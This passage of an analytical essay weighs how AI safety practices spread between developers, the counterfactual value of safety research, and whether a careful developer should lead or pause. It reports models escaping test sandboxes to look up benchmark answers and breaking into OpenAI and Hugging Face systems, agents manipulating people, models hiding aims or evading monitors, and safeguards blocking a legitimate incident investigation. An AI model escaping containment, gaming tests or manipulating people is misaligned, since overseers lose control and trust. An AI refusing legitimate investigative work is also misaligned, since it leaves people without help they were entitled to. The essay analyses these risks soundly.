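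It is unclear whether Moonshot AI got the idea from the 2025 research. Maier's detailed account of the section on hacking in Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* mentions no credit to those papers or to another developer. In that account, Moonshot's reasons come from its own measurements. But the blog post is a product announcement, and companies often leave citations out of those, so a missing one would prove little.

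Moonshot also had its own reasons to act. In July the British and American governments reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests, and in August K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only a week before the launch, too late to have shaped the training, although Moonshot may have expected them. A spillover is plausible because the research was public, similar and a year old, but there is no stronger evidence of one.

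Anthropic's safeguards may also have limited Moonshot's model K3 by accident. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other things. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyberattack help, so the training data would have contained few examples. The effect didn't last. Within three months, further training had raised Moonshot's score from 33.3% to 81%, even with the filtering.

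### How the less careful developers compare

If good safety practice spread reliably, the gap between the best and worst developers should narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the edition of July 2026 use American school grades, on a scale where A is worth 4 points and F is worth none. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the newer grades for the top and bottom of the list:

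| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F, seventh place |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | Above F |
| Meta | D (1.10) | Above F, fourth place |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | Above F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F, last place |

In December the top three companies averaged 2.35 points and the other five 1.08. Since then Meta has moved up, but xAI and DeepSeek have dropped to a failing grade. No company received more than a C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Seven experts gave the July grades using 37 indicators, and since judges and indicators can change between editions, small changes in grades mean little. The grades also measure practices and openness, which are only a rough guide to each company's own risk. Even so, there is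 no sign in them that the leaders are raising the others' standards.

The reviewers attribute the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. This is evidence that safety practices can spread through law, though China's rules may not have been influenced by a competitor's example.

Chinese developers also publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private, but they have barely adopted the practice of publishing a safety report with each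 new model, which is one of the easiest to copy.

Tests of the models themselves support the same conclusion. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models act as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

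K3 was thus well behind the leaders in ability, but its safeguards didn't stop it from trying any of this. The American models' scores can't be used to compare safeguards, because the testers had switched those off to measure what the models could do, though they are on in the public versions. GLM-5.2's safeguards also permitted help with developing cyberattacks, although CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls its performance on safeguards and security mixed overall.

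Dangerous capabilities are meanwhile spreading quickly. Import AI (2026) quotes UK AISI's finding that the best open models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI (2026) warns that people with access to the best closed systems have limited time to strengthen their defences before the same abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

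In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous. In late September, it published tests of GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai (summarised in Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Anthropic's caution gave defenders about five months to prepare, which may have been very useful, but it didn't persuade Z.ai to keep a similarly capable model closed.

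### What survives once the weights are public

A spillover can also disappear after a developer adopts it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor use, close accounts and update its safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run, and it can't recall them. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Open models that people have altered specifically to stop refusals have almost no guardrails left.

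This makes some safety methods far more useful than others to an open-weight developer. Training a model to refuse, or placing a filter between it and the user, can work well for a hosted product but gives little protection against someone who has the weights. The 2025 retraining experiment suggests that removing dangerous knowledge during training is more durable. Moonshot therefore picked one of the few kinds of safeguard that could still work after the weights are published, even if it achieved only a modest reduction.

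In the formula, s depends on both what B does before release and what happens afterward. If C adopts a method that would cut its risk from 30% to 20%, but people quickly remove it from half the copies that matter, C's risk might fall only to 25%. When copies without the safeguard are easy to find, people who want to do harm will choose them, and the reduction could be close to zero. Removal matters less for accidents involving ordinary users, because most of them have no reason to remove the safeguard.

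### What holds sharing back

An effective alignment method would often improve a product too, so sharing it means giving competitors valuable knowledge. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement that March. The companies that agreed to share say little about what they exchange, and Felstead points out that very few details of how the agreement works are public. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member, so whatever the members shared was unlikely to reach several of the developers that needed it most.

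Competition law is another obstacle. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, fix prices or divide markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can also break it. An agreement to pause development looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. A shared test for deception is much less likely to cause legal trouble, although a testing timetable could reveal when a company plans to launch.

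Felstead argues that legal doubt can deter useful cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. The US government added to that doubt in 2024 by withdrawing its general guidelines on when competitors may collaborate. That same year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

Some safeguards are also expensive or hard to transfer. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of filters against dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its model. A rival with thin profit margins might have refused to adopt them, though Anthropic has since developed filters that need less computing. Other safeguards depend on the model they were built for, so a developer adopting them may have to redo much of the work. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model doesn't work on a different one, and a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning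 is useless if the model doesn't produce any.

Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation based on existing American frameworks for joint research and information sharing. Under a 1984 law, courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, and companies that register a venture face claims only for actual damages rather than triple damages. In 2015, Congress also gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

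With similar protection, AI developers could report accidents and near misses to one another, exchange alignment methods, build models together only for testing, and agree on technical standards. They could also pool computing power for safety research, which would help developers that can't afford enough of their own. An agreement to pause when tests reveal a specified danger would need the clearest legal protection, because it limits output.

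Reforms like these would mainly help companies that already want to cooperate. They would raise p, the chance of adoption, where legal concerns are the obstacle, but would do little where the obstacle is secrecy or indifference. Changing American antitrust law would also not give DeepSeek a new reason to adopt Anthropic's methods, or Anthropic a new reason to explain them to DeepSeek.

### How strong the evidence is

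Developers have most readily copied methods that also improve a product or are easy to announce. They have been slower to adopt safeguards that cost money or restrict what they can release. An estimate should therefore vary p and s together. Suppose a commercially attractive method has a 90% chance of reaching B but would lower its risk by only one percentage point, while a costly safeguard has a 10% chance but would lower it by five. If A's risk is 10% and C's is 30%, the attractive method adds 0.57 percentage points to expected survival and the costly one adds 0.32. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why wide adoption and a large reduction in risk need separate evidence.

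| Case | Evidence that it spread between developers | Would it have appeared anyway? | Evidence that it lowered rivals' own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Strong, with near-universal use and open credit | Very probably, perhaps later | Mixed, because it also made AI more profitable |
| Written principles | Strong, with citations by DeepSeek and OpenAI | Plausibly | Weak |
| Published safety frameworks | Strong for the documents, weaker for the practices | Probably, given pressure from governments | Weak |
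| Sparse autoencoders | Strong, within about a year | Almost certainly, since another group had them too | Very weak |
| Petri | Good for outside evaluators, weak for rival developers | Probably | Indirect |
| The OpenAI and Anthropic tests | Certain, but only one exercise | Other testers might have found some of the faults | No repair clearly traced to the tests |
| Filtering in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weak, resting on timing and similarity | Quite possibly | Moderate for hacking, with a fall from 90.5% to 81% |
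| Distillation from Anthropic's model | Speculative | Unlikely without Anthropic's filters | Temporary at best |

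## Would the work have been done anyway, and can it do harm?

In the examples so far, A's own risk stays at 20% unless its safety team does the work. But someone else might have made part of the improvement, and that part is called replacement. If half of A's improvement would have happened anyway, A's risk without the team would have been 15%. The chance of survival would then have been 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 47.6%, and the team's work raises it to 50.4%. The gain falls from 5.6 percentage points to 2.8.

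If m is the share of the improvement d that would have happened anyway, the gain is

d(1 − m)(1 − b)(1 − c)

The expected gain is the same if m is instead the chance that someone else would have made the whole improvement.

Often another team would have done the same work later. Take the constant hazards of 2%, 2% and 3% a year, with the danger ending after ten years. If A's team halves A's hazard at the start, the chance of survival rises from 49.7% to 54.9%, a gain of 5.2 points. If another team would have done this a year later, the gain is only about half a point. A year's head start would be worth much more if most of the danger fell in that year.

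A's other staff, a rival's staff or university researchers could do the work instead. Companies are now the most likely source of a replacement because they increasingly do safety research themselves, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* points out.

AI systems could also do the work later. Some people dismiss research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, because aligned AIs could do it later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* argues that the same reasoning lowers the value of today's alignment research, since OpenAI and Anthropic plan to hand much of that to AIs too. AIs may be able to do such research soon. In September 2026 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years (Liu 2026, *Senate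 Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But a developer can't rely on automated researchers to establish their own trustworthiness. The discount should therefore be large for work that can wait, but small for work that must be done before those researchers can be trusted.

### What companies would pay for themselves

Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, since an agent that deletes a customer's files loses business. Suppose A is willing to pay for 100 safety researchers because it expects that a 101st would cost more than they would bring in. A charity then funds 20 outsiders to do the same kind of work and publishes their results. A uses the results and employs 20 fewer researchers. The total is still 100, so the charity has only saved A money.

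People who make this argument conclude that a grant should be judged by whether it changes the level of safety at which companies stop paying for more, not by the amount of research it funds. They don't deny that ordinary counterfactual reasoning would give the same answer, but they think people usually apply it too narrowly, by asking what one researcher would have done instead rather than how a company would adjust its budget.

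The logic is sound, but the displacement is complete only if A would have bought exactly this work and cuts its own spending by the full amount. If A let only ten people go, half the charity's contribution would remain. Nobody seems to have measured how much companies cut back. Outside work could also lead A to spend more, if a free tool made each of its researchers productive enough to justify hiring others. C can also use published research, though it might have bought almost no safety work itself.

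Some work would not have been done anyway, because companies have no reason to fund it. Examples include ambitious alignment research that would pay off only with far more capable systems, ways of checking whether countries are complying with a treaty on AI, and campaigning for laws. Neglected work isn't necessarily valuable, since a company may also ignore an idea because it won't work.

Jobs on company safety teams can still be worthwhile under this argument. A company that wants only better test results may train its models to hide their faults, and staff who care about preventing catastrophe are more likely to notice and object. If they hadn't taken the job, the company might have hired someone else who would have done it differently.

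### When a failure serves as a warning

How much companies spend on safety also depends on how dangerous they, their customers and governments think AI is. A visible failure can suddenly increase that spending, and the clearest recent example is the Hugging Face incident.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers that were meant to be isolated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet, exchanged discoveries and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, largely in search of answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

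OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some of its training, moved staff to security and alignment work, and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) describes separate demands for information in September.

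Law has moved more slowly than opinion. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while the White House preferred the voluntary accord. By early December Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Similar failures disclosed by other companies and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher also contributed to this progress, but Congress probably would not have moved as far without the incident.

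If small failures frighten people into acting, a safety team that prevents a small failure may also prevent the reaction. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. If someone had extended the monitoring to these tests in June, Hugging Face would have been spared, and Congress might never have heard about the problem.

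This effect could outweigh the direct benefit. As a rough example, suppose A's work halves A's own risk, which raises survival by 5.6 points, but also prevents a minor public failure that might have led to a law halving the risk of all three developers. The law would have raised survival from 44.8% to 68.9%, or by about 24 points. The work does more harm than good if the failure had more than about a 23% chance of producing that law.

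That is a high bar for any single incident, and the true bar is higher, because A's caution only delays the reaction if B or C would soon have had a similar failure, and because frightened governments can pass bad laws. The argument fails altogether once AI systems are capable of taking over, since the next failure might then be the catastrophe itself. Nobody knows when that point will come, so it is reckless to leave faults in place deliberately to alert politicians to the danger.

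Developers can also provide warnings before anyone is hurt, by catching failures early and publishing them. Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that companies may never disclose many incidents. Monitoring models for misbehavior and requiring developers to report what they catch would keep most of the information and avoid most of the damage. These reports might frighten people less, but work that helps developers detect and explain failures still removes much less of the warning than work that makes the symptoms disappear.

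### Could safety research put reckless developers ahead?

Critics of technical safety research have another objection, which is that without regulation only careful developers will use it. The argument has four premises:

- Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Developers with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
- Reckless developers are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.
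- Without regulation, careful developers adopt more of the new safety methods than reckless ones do.

Each new method then slows the careful developers further. A lead tends to grow through investment and AI that helps build its successor, so the reckless developers eventually pull far ahead. On this view, when regulation is weak, strong safety research results in a more reckless leader than weak research would.

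The third premise is close to a definition. The fourth fits the evidence on how safety practices have spread, since the companies with the worst ratings have adopted the fewest of them. The first is plausible, but followers can copy a leader's discoveries, and the best open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones.

The second premise is the weakest, as at least one proponent of the argument concedes. Some safety methods make a product better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment techniques can help their users rather than "tax" them. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a speaker from the research nonprofit FAR AI similarly urged researchers, while international regulation is lacking, to aim for methods so good that everybody wants them, as happened with human feedback.

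Other methods do slow the developers that use them. OpenAI says its response to the July incident brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate customers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead turned to a less careful developer, Z.ai, and ran the open model GLM-5.2 in-house.

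So the second and fourth premises are rarely equally true of the same method. Reckless developers will also want a method that improves the product, and it gives them no advantage over careful ones. If a method holds a developer back, adoption will be uneven and the argument applies. The objection therefore applies mainly to long tests, strict safeguards and pauses that only some developers adopt.

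Even for these, the harm depends on how far the careful developer falls behind. The argument depends on something like the rule that only the first developer to finish matters. Under that rule, the risk of catastrophe was 23.3% when A, B and C were equally likely to finish first. Suppose A halves its own risk but falls behind as a result, and B and C share the chances that A loses. A's chance of finishing first would have to drop from one third to one ninth to bring the total risk back to 23.3%. If C, the most dangerous of the three, gained everything A lost, a drop to one sixth would be enough.

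A's caution therefore does net harm only if it reduces A's chance of winning by at least half. One expensive test probably wouldn't reduce it that much, but years of slower progress might if leads compound. When every developer's failure counts, as in the product model, losing the lead does no harm in itself, and A's caution does net harm only if it makes B or C more dangerous.

People who accept the argument usually recommend moving money from safety research to policy, because a rule that makes every developer adopt a costly method removes the disadvantage of adopting it alone. But regulators need something specific to require, and much of that comes from the research.

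### Safety work that makes AI more useful

A method that everyone wants can bring dangerous AI closer. The longest-running dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. Training on human judgements also gives researchers realistic examples of failure, such as models that learn to mislead the people judging them. He thought simpler methods worked nearly as well commercially, and companies would have developed RLHF anyway as its value grew. Holding it back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer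 and then invest in a more sudden rush.

A commenter disagreed about how much RLHF had mattered. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. They estimated that RLHF had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT's success was due more to its free, convenient chat window and the underlying model's progress since GPT-3. He added that training on well-written example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF.

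The evidence available in early 2023 was inconclusive. OpenAI had trained one version of its model on highly rated answers and the next with RLHF. Some users found the newer version much better at conversation, but it may also have differed in other ways, such as its training data. The commenter also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed, from outside the company, to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that it looked commercially hopeless.

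The two came closer to agreeing once they compared the $10 billion with all spending on AI, which the commenter put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that not releasing it would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the extra money was several times as harmful as average AI spending, because more of it went directly towards building general intelligence. Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

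Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have, because it advanced capabilities. The reply was that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. That answers the dilemma, but both the benefits and the harms have to be compared with what would have happened without the work. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, Christiano's team gets credit for one year of better alignment research and blame for one year of better products.

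The criticism has continued. Gwern, in *OpenAI mojo*, notes that people often hold RLHF against safety research as a whole. henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, calls the method essential to building dangerous AI, but admits that it might all have happened anyway. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, which discusses a retrospective by the researcher Richard Ngo, lists alignment research that closely resembles capability research, especially building automated alignment researchers, as one of the field's mistakes. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* replies to the broader charge that people worried about safety started the AI race. It accepts that the early safety-minded companies sped up progress, but argues that without them safety might not have been a focus at all.

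None of these later contributions measures the effect, so Christiano's figure of one to four weeks remains a useful starting point. To compare it with a safety benefit, suppose that an extra year of preparation would lower total risk by five percentage points. Losing four weeks would then raise total risk by about 0.4 points. If B and C carry risks of 20% and 30%, a method used only by A would offset that by cutting A's own risk by 0.7 points. If the extra year lowered total risk by 20 points instead, the method would have to cut A's risk by nearly three. The side effect therefore isn't decisive for work that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, but it could be for work that mostly makes chatbots polite.

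Safety work can also do harm by making a dangerous system safe enough for its developer to release. Suppose A will release a system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Without safety work the risk would be 30%, so A keeps the system switched off. Safety work cuts the risk to 9%, so A releases the system, and the risk from A rises from nearly zero to 9%. The work has therefore increased A's risk, whereas the risk compensation in Gan's model cancels only part of the gain.

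The example works only if A tolerates far more risk than the public would and nothing else would persuade it to release the system. A can also learn from a partly aligned system and stop if the system fails in small ways first. But if safety work removes the small failures and leaves the fatal one, A may feel confident in a system that is still dangerous.

### What published estimates count

Attempts to quantify the value of safety work usually don't estimate its effect on total risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models of programmes that recruit and train safety researchers. The models measure research in quality-adjusted research years, which weight each year by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. They compare participants' likely careers with and without a programme, which accounts for one way the research might have happened anyway. But they count only additional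 research, so their results don't include the risks that other developers pose.

To see how much this could matter, imagine a programme that adds 20 such years, and suppose that 100 of them would cut A's own risk by one percentage point. The programme then cuts A's risk by 0.2 of a point. These inputs are invented, but the comparisons between the rows don't depend on them:

| What the estimate includes | Fall in total risk, in points |
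|---|---|
| The extra research, with A as the only danger | 0.20 |
| B's and C's risks of 20% and 30% as well | 0.11 |
| Also, A would have paid for half of the work itself | 0.06 |
| Also, B and C use the results and each cut their own risk by 0.1 of a point | 0.18 |

The same 20 research years can be worth 0.06 of a point or three times that. In the last row, two thirds of the benefit comes from B and C, so publishing results that B and C can use matters more than how much A benefits.

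The estimates in the dispute over human feedback have the opposite gap, because they include weeks of acceleration but omit any reduction in risk. A full estimate needs both. If a year of preparation is worth five points, the programme in the last row would have to bring dangerous AI forward by about 13 days to cancel its benefit. That is several times the effect Christiano guessed for his own work on RLHF, so a programme of this size would probably still do more good than harm.

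## Can a careful developer lower the others' risk by leading or by stopping?

A's safety team can't repair B's or C's models, but A may still be able to reduce the danger from them. It could keep its lead and use it to protect everybody, or it could stop building frontier systems, explain why, and hope that other developers or governments act too. Most people on both sides would prefer a common rule that slows every developer at once, but they disagree about what a careful company should do while there isn't one.

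In the product model, A can raise the chance of survival by stopping, even if nobody follows. With A's risk at 10%, B's at 20% and C's at 30%, the chance of survival is 50.4%. If A stops, its own risk falls to zero and the chance of survival rises to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Leading can beat this only if it makes B and C safer than they would be after A stopped. If they wouldn't react to A's stopping, A's lead would have to cut each one's risk by about a sixth.

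The answer changes if only the first developer to finish matters. Suppose all three are equally likely to finish first. With A in the race, the chance of survival is 80%. If A drops out, B and C each have an even chance of finishing first, and the chance of survival falls to 75%. Under this assumption, A should stay in the race as long as it is safer than whoever would win in its place.

### The case for leading

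The blogger Scott Alexander defended one version of the plan to lead in "Against SURA", which set off a long argument in the autumn of 2026. This version, Plan C, is his fallback if governments don't agree to his first choice, a worldwide pause (Plan A). Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes Plan C. According to his summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), companies that take alignment seriously first widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

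The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that precautions such as closer monitoring during training take money and time that only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. He adds that if the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.

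A leader's aligned systems might also defend everyone else. Amodei expects such systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. With A's risk at 10%, survival would rise from 50.4% to 68.9% if these systems prevented half of the catastrophes B and C would otherwise cause. That gain of 18.5 points is more than three times what A achieved by halving its own risk.

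For all this to work, five things have to be true:

- A stays ahead of the careless developers.
- A knows when to slow down, and does so.
- A's systems really are aligned.
- Defence can keep pace with attack.
- A does not abuse the power that its lead gives it.

If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%.

### Could a leader do what the plan requires?

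A lead may be too short to achieve much. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If an extra year of preparation lowered total risk by five percentage points, a three-month lead spent entirely on safety would, at the same rate, lower it by 1.25 points. The United States could lengthen its lead by slowing China down instead of speeding up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose. These bills would not lengthen A's lead over an American rival.

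A also has to judge how dangerous its own systems are and how close its rivals have come. It can't see either clearly, because models can detect tests and competitors keep their strongest models private. A may waste its lead if it slows too early, and may be unable to correct the mistake if it slows too late. Tom Davidson suggests in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that an international pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI is capable enough to help solve the problems. A leader has the same reason to save its pause for later, but the longer it waits, the more dangerous a misjudgement becomes.

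A leader that recognises the right moment must also be willing to act. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A long pause would now cost many more investors money.

The events of 2026 make it hard to take alignment for granted. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who want all developers to stop, recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. In a similar incident involving Anthropic, agents manipulated people. None of this caused a catastrophe, and developers can correct faults they have seen. But if A relies on a system that has learned to hide its aims, A's own failure will also leave everyone unprotected.

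The best evidence on whether defence can keep up comes from hacking. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, soon after discovering what Mythos could do. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. An open model took five months to nearly catch up, which was long enough to repair a lot of software. The same head start would be much less useful against a new pathogen, because people are harder to protect than programs. Decker thinks the most likely catastrophe is an AI that evades the AIs monitoring it for long enough to do something like release a biological weapon. Defenders would need to catch such an AI early.

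The surest way to protect the world from a reckless developer would be to shut down its systems. But a company that could do this to every rival could also shut down the systems of its critics, or of a government that tried to regulate it. Better alignment doesn't remove this danger, because a perfectly aligned system would still do what its owners wanted. So as a careful developer became better able to protect the world, the world would have to trust it more.

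### The case for stopping

Alexander coined "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that a company worried about alignment must stop regardless of what its competitors do, that its worried employees must quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country must restrict AI even if other countries keep racing. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the full definition, under which SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

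In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander supports working for Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen. In many of the futures where humanity survives, companies therefore got through under Plan C, which required careful people at the leading companies. If the careful companies stop and their staff resign, only careless people will be left to carry out Plan C. Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of four assumptions: alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, racing is wrong whatever its consequences, racing uses up valuable time, and resignations help bring about a pause. He also doubts that SURA improves the chances of Plan A.

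Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. Irving defends a pause that ends if it doesn't cause others to pause. The company would announce that it had stopped capability research, which could mean only its frontier training runs or its smaller experiments as well. It would move the researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every competitor, and work with others to strengthen the definition later.

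This answers the complaint that people who want to stop have no plan for an uncooperative world. However, the company still has to decide whether the others are following. Suppose B announces a pause, C says nothing, and a Chinese laboratory releases no new models for three months. Should A resume? Irving argues that companies don't always agree more readily to a conditional pause than to a plain one, because a conditional pause commits them to acting on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Companies tend not to act on such evidence.

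Mowshowitz accepts that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He is unsure, but he thinks a reasonable campaign for stopping would probably help even under Plan C, and that the two efforts can support each other. In his view, a company needs "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. He also thinks resignations from leading companies work when people use them to raise the alarm. An Anthropic researcher's resignation added to the pressure on the industry in September, which gives this view some support. Because a company can replace one employee fairly easily, a resignation probably achieves more as a warning than by slowing the company down.

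### Does racing for good ends make a difference?

Buterin objects to the form of Plan C, which he compares to the openly nationalistic argument that America must build powerful AI before its enemies do. The tone is different, but in both cases people who believe they are the good side speed up so they can act before the bad side becomes dangerous. Alexander himself once praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks racing is more like violence, because a developer's good intentions don't make its computers run faster. He also applies the old moral test of behaving in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. If every developer that trusted itself more than its rivals raced, everyone would race.

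The objection is strong because the people running a company are bad judges of whether it is the careful one. But it doesn't show that all developers in the race are equally dangerous. If A's own risk really is 10% and C's is 30%, it matters which finishes first, even if both give the same reasons for racing.

Alexander replied to Buterin that he wants a mutual pause first, and failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He rejects unilateral surrender after bargaining has failed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons at length. Alexander thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like nobody to have nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

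Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself too, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels, and then restore democracy. If the government defeats the cartels, should it reward the citizens or arrest them as well?

Pace is right that Alexander's examples omit a risk: a frontier developer might destroy the world by trying to defend it, whereas a Ukrainian soldier wouldn't. But Pace starts from a point after the government has dealt with the cartels, while Alexander asks what to do when they are still winning. A government that could stop B and C could presumably stop A too, so the choice between leading and stopping would hardly arise.

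Much of this dispute is about facts, so evidence could change minds. Alexander doubts that other companies and countries would stop, while Irving thinks it is worth finding out whether they would. Either of them could also be wrong about how long the lead is, or about how much alignment research anyone could finish during it.

Other parts of the dispute are ethical, so no estimate of the lead will settle them. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong regardless of their results), but he finds it hard to avoid concluding that building something that could cause human extinction is such an act. Someone who agrees could refuse to build it even if refusing made extinction slightly more likely. Alexander's comparisons, by contrast, assume that choosing the lesser evil is acceptable.

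### Anthropic's answer is to slow down

In his second essay, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He thinks setting an example still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less well.

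In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) disputes the weight people give to the benefits lost by stopping AI. Grace argues that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little, and that a society that had stopped would be unlikely to forget about such a useful technology for long. This answers the fear of a permanent halt well, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state would keep developing AI.

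In the essay, Amodei proposes American legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit their models to outside tests, and give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have. A speed limit would stop AI systems from building their successors without human involvement, a process called full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Finally, the law would govern the pace of frontier development itself.

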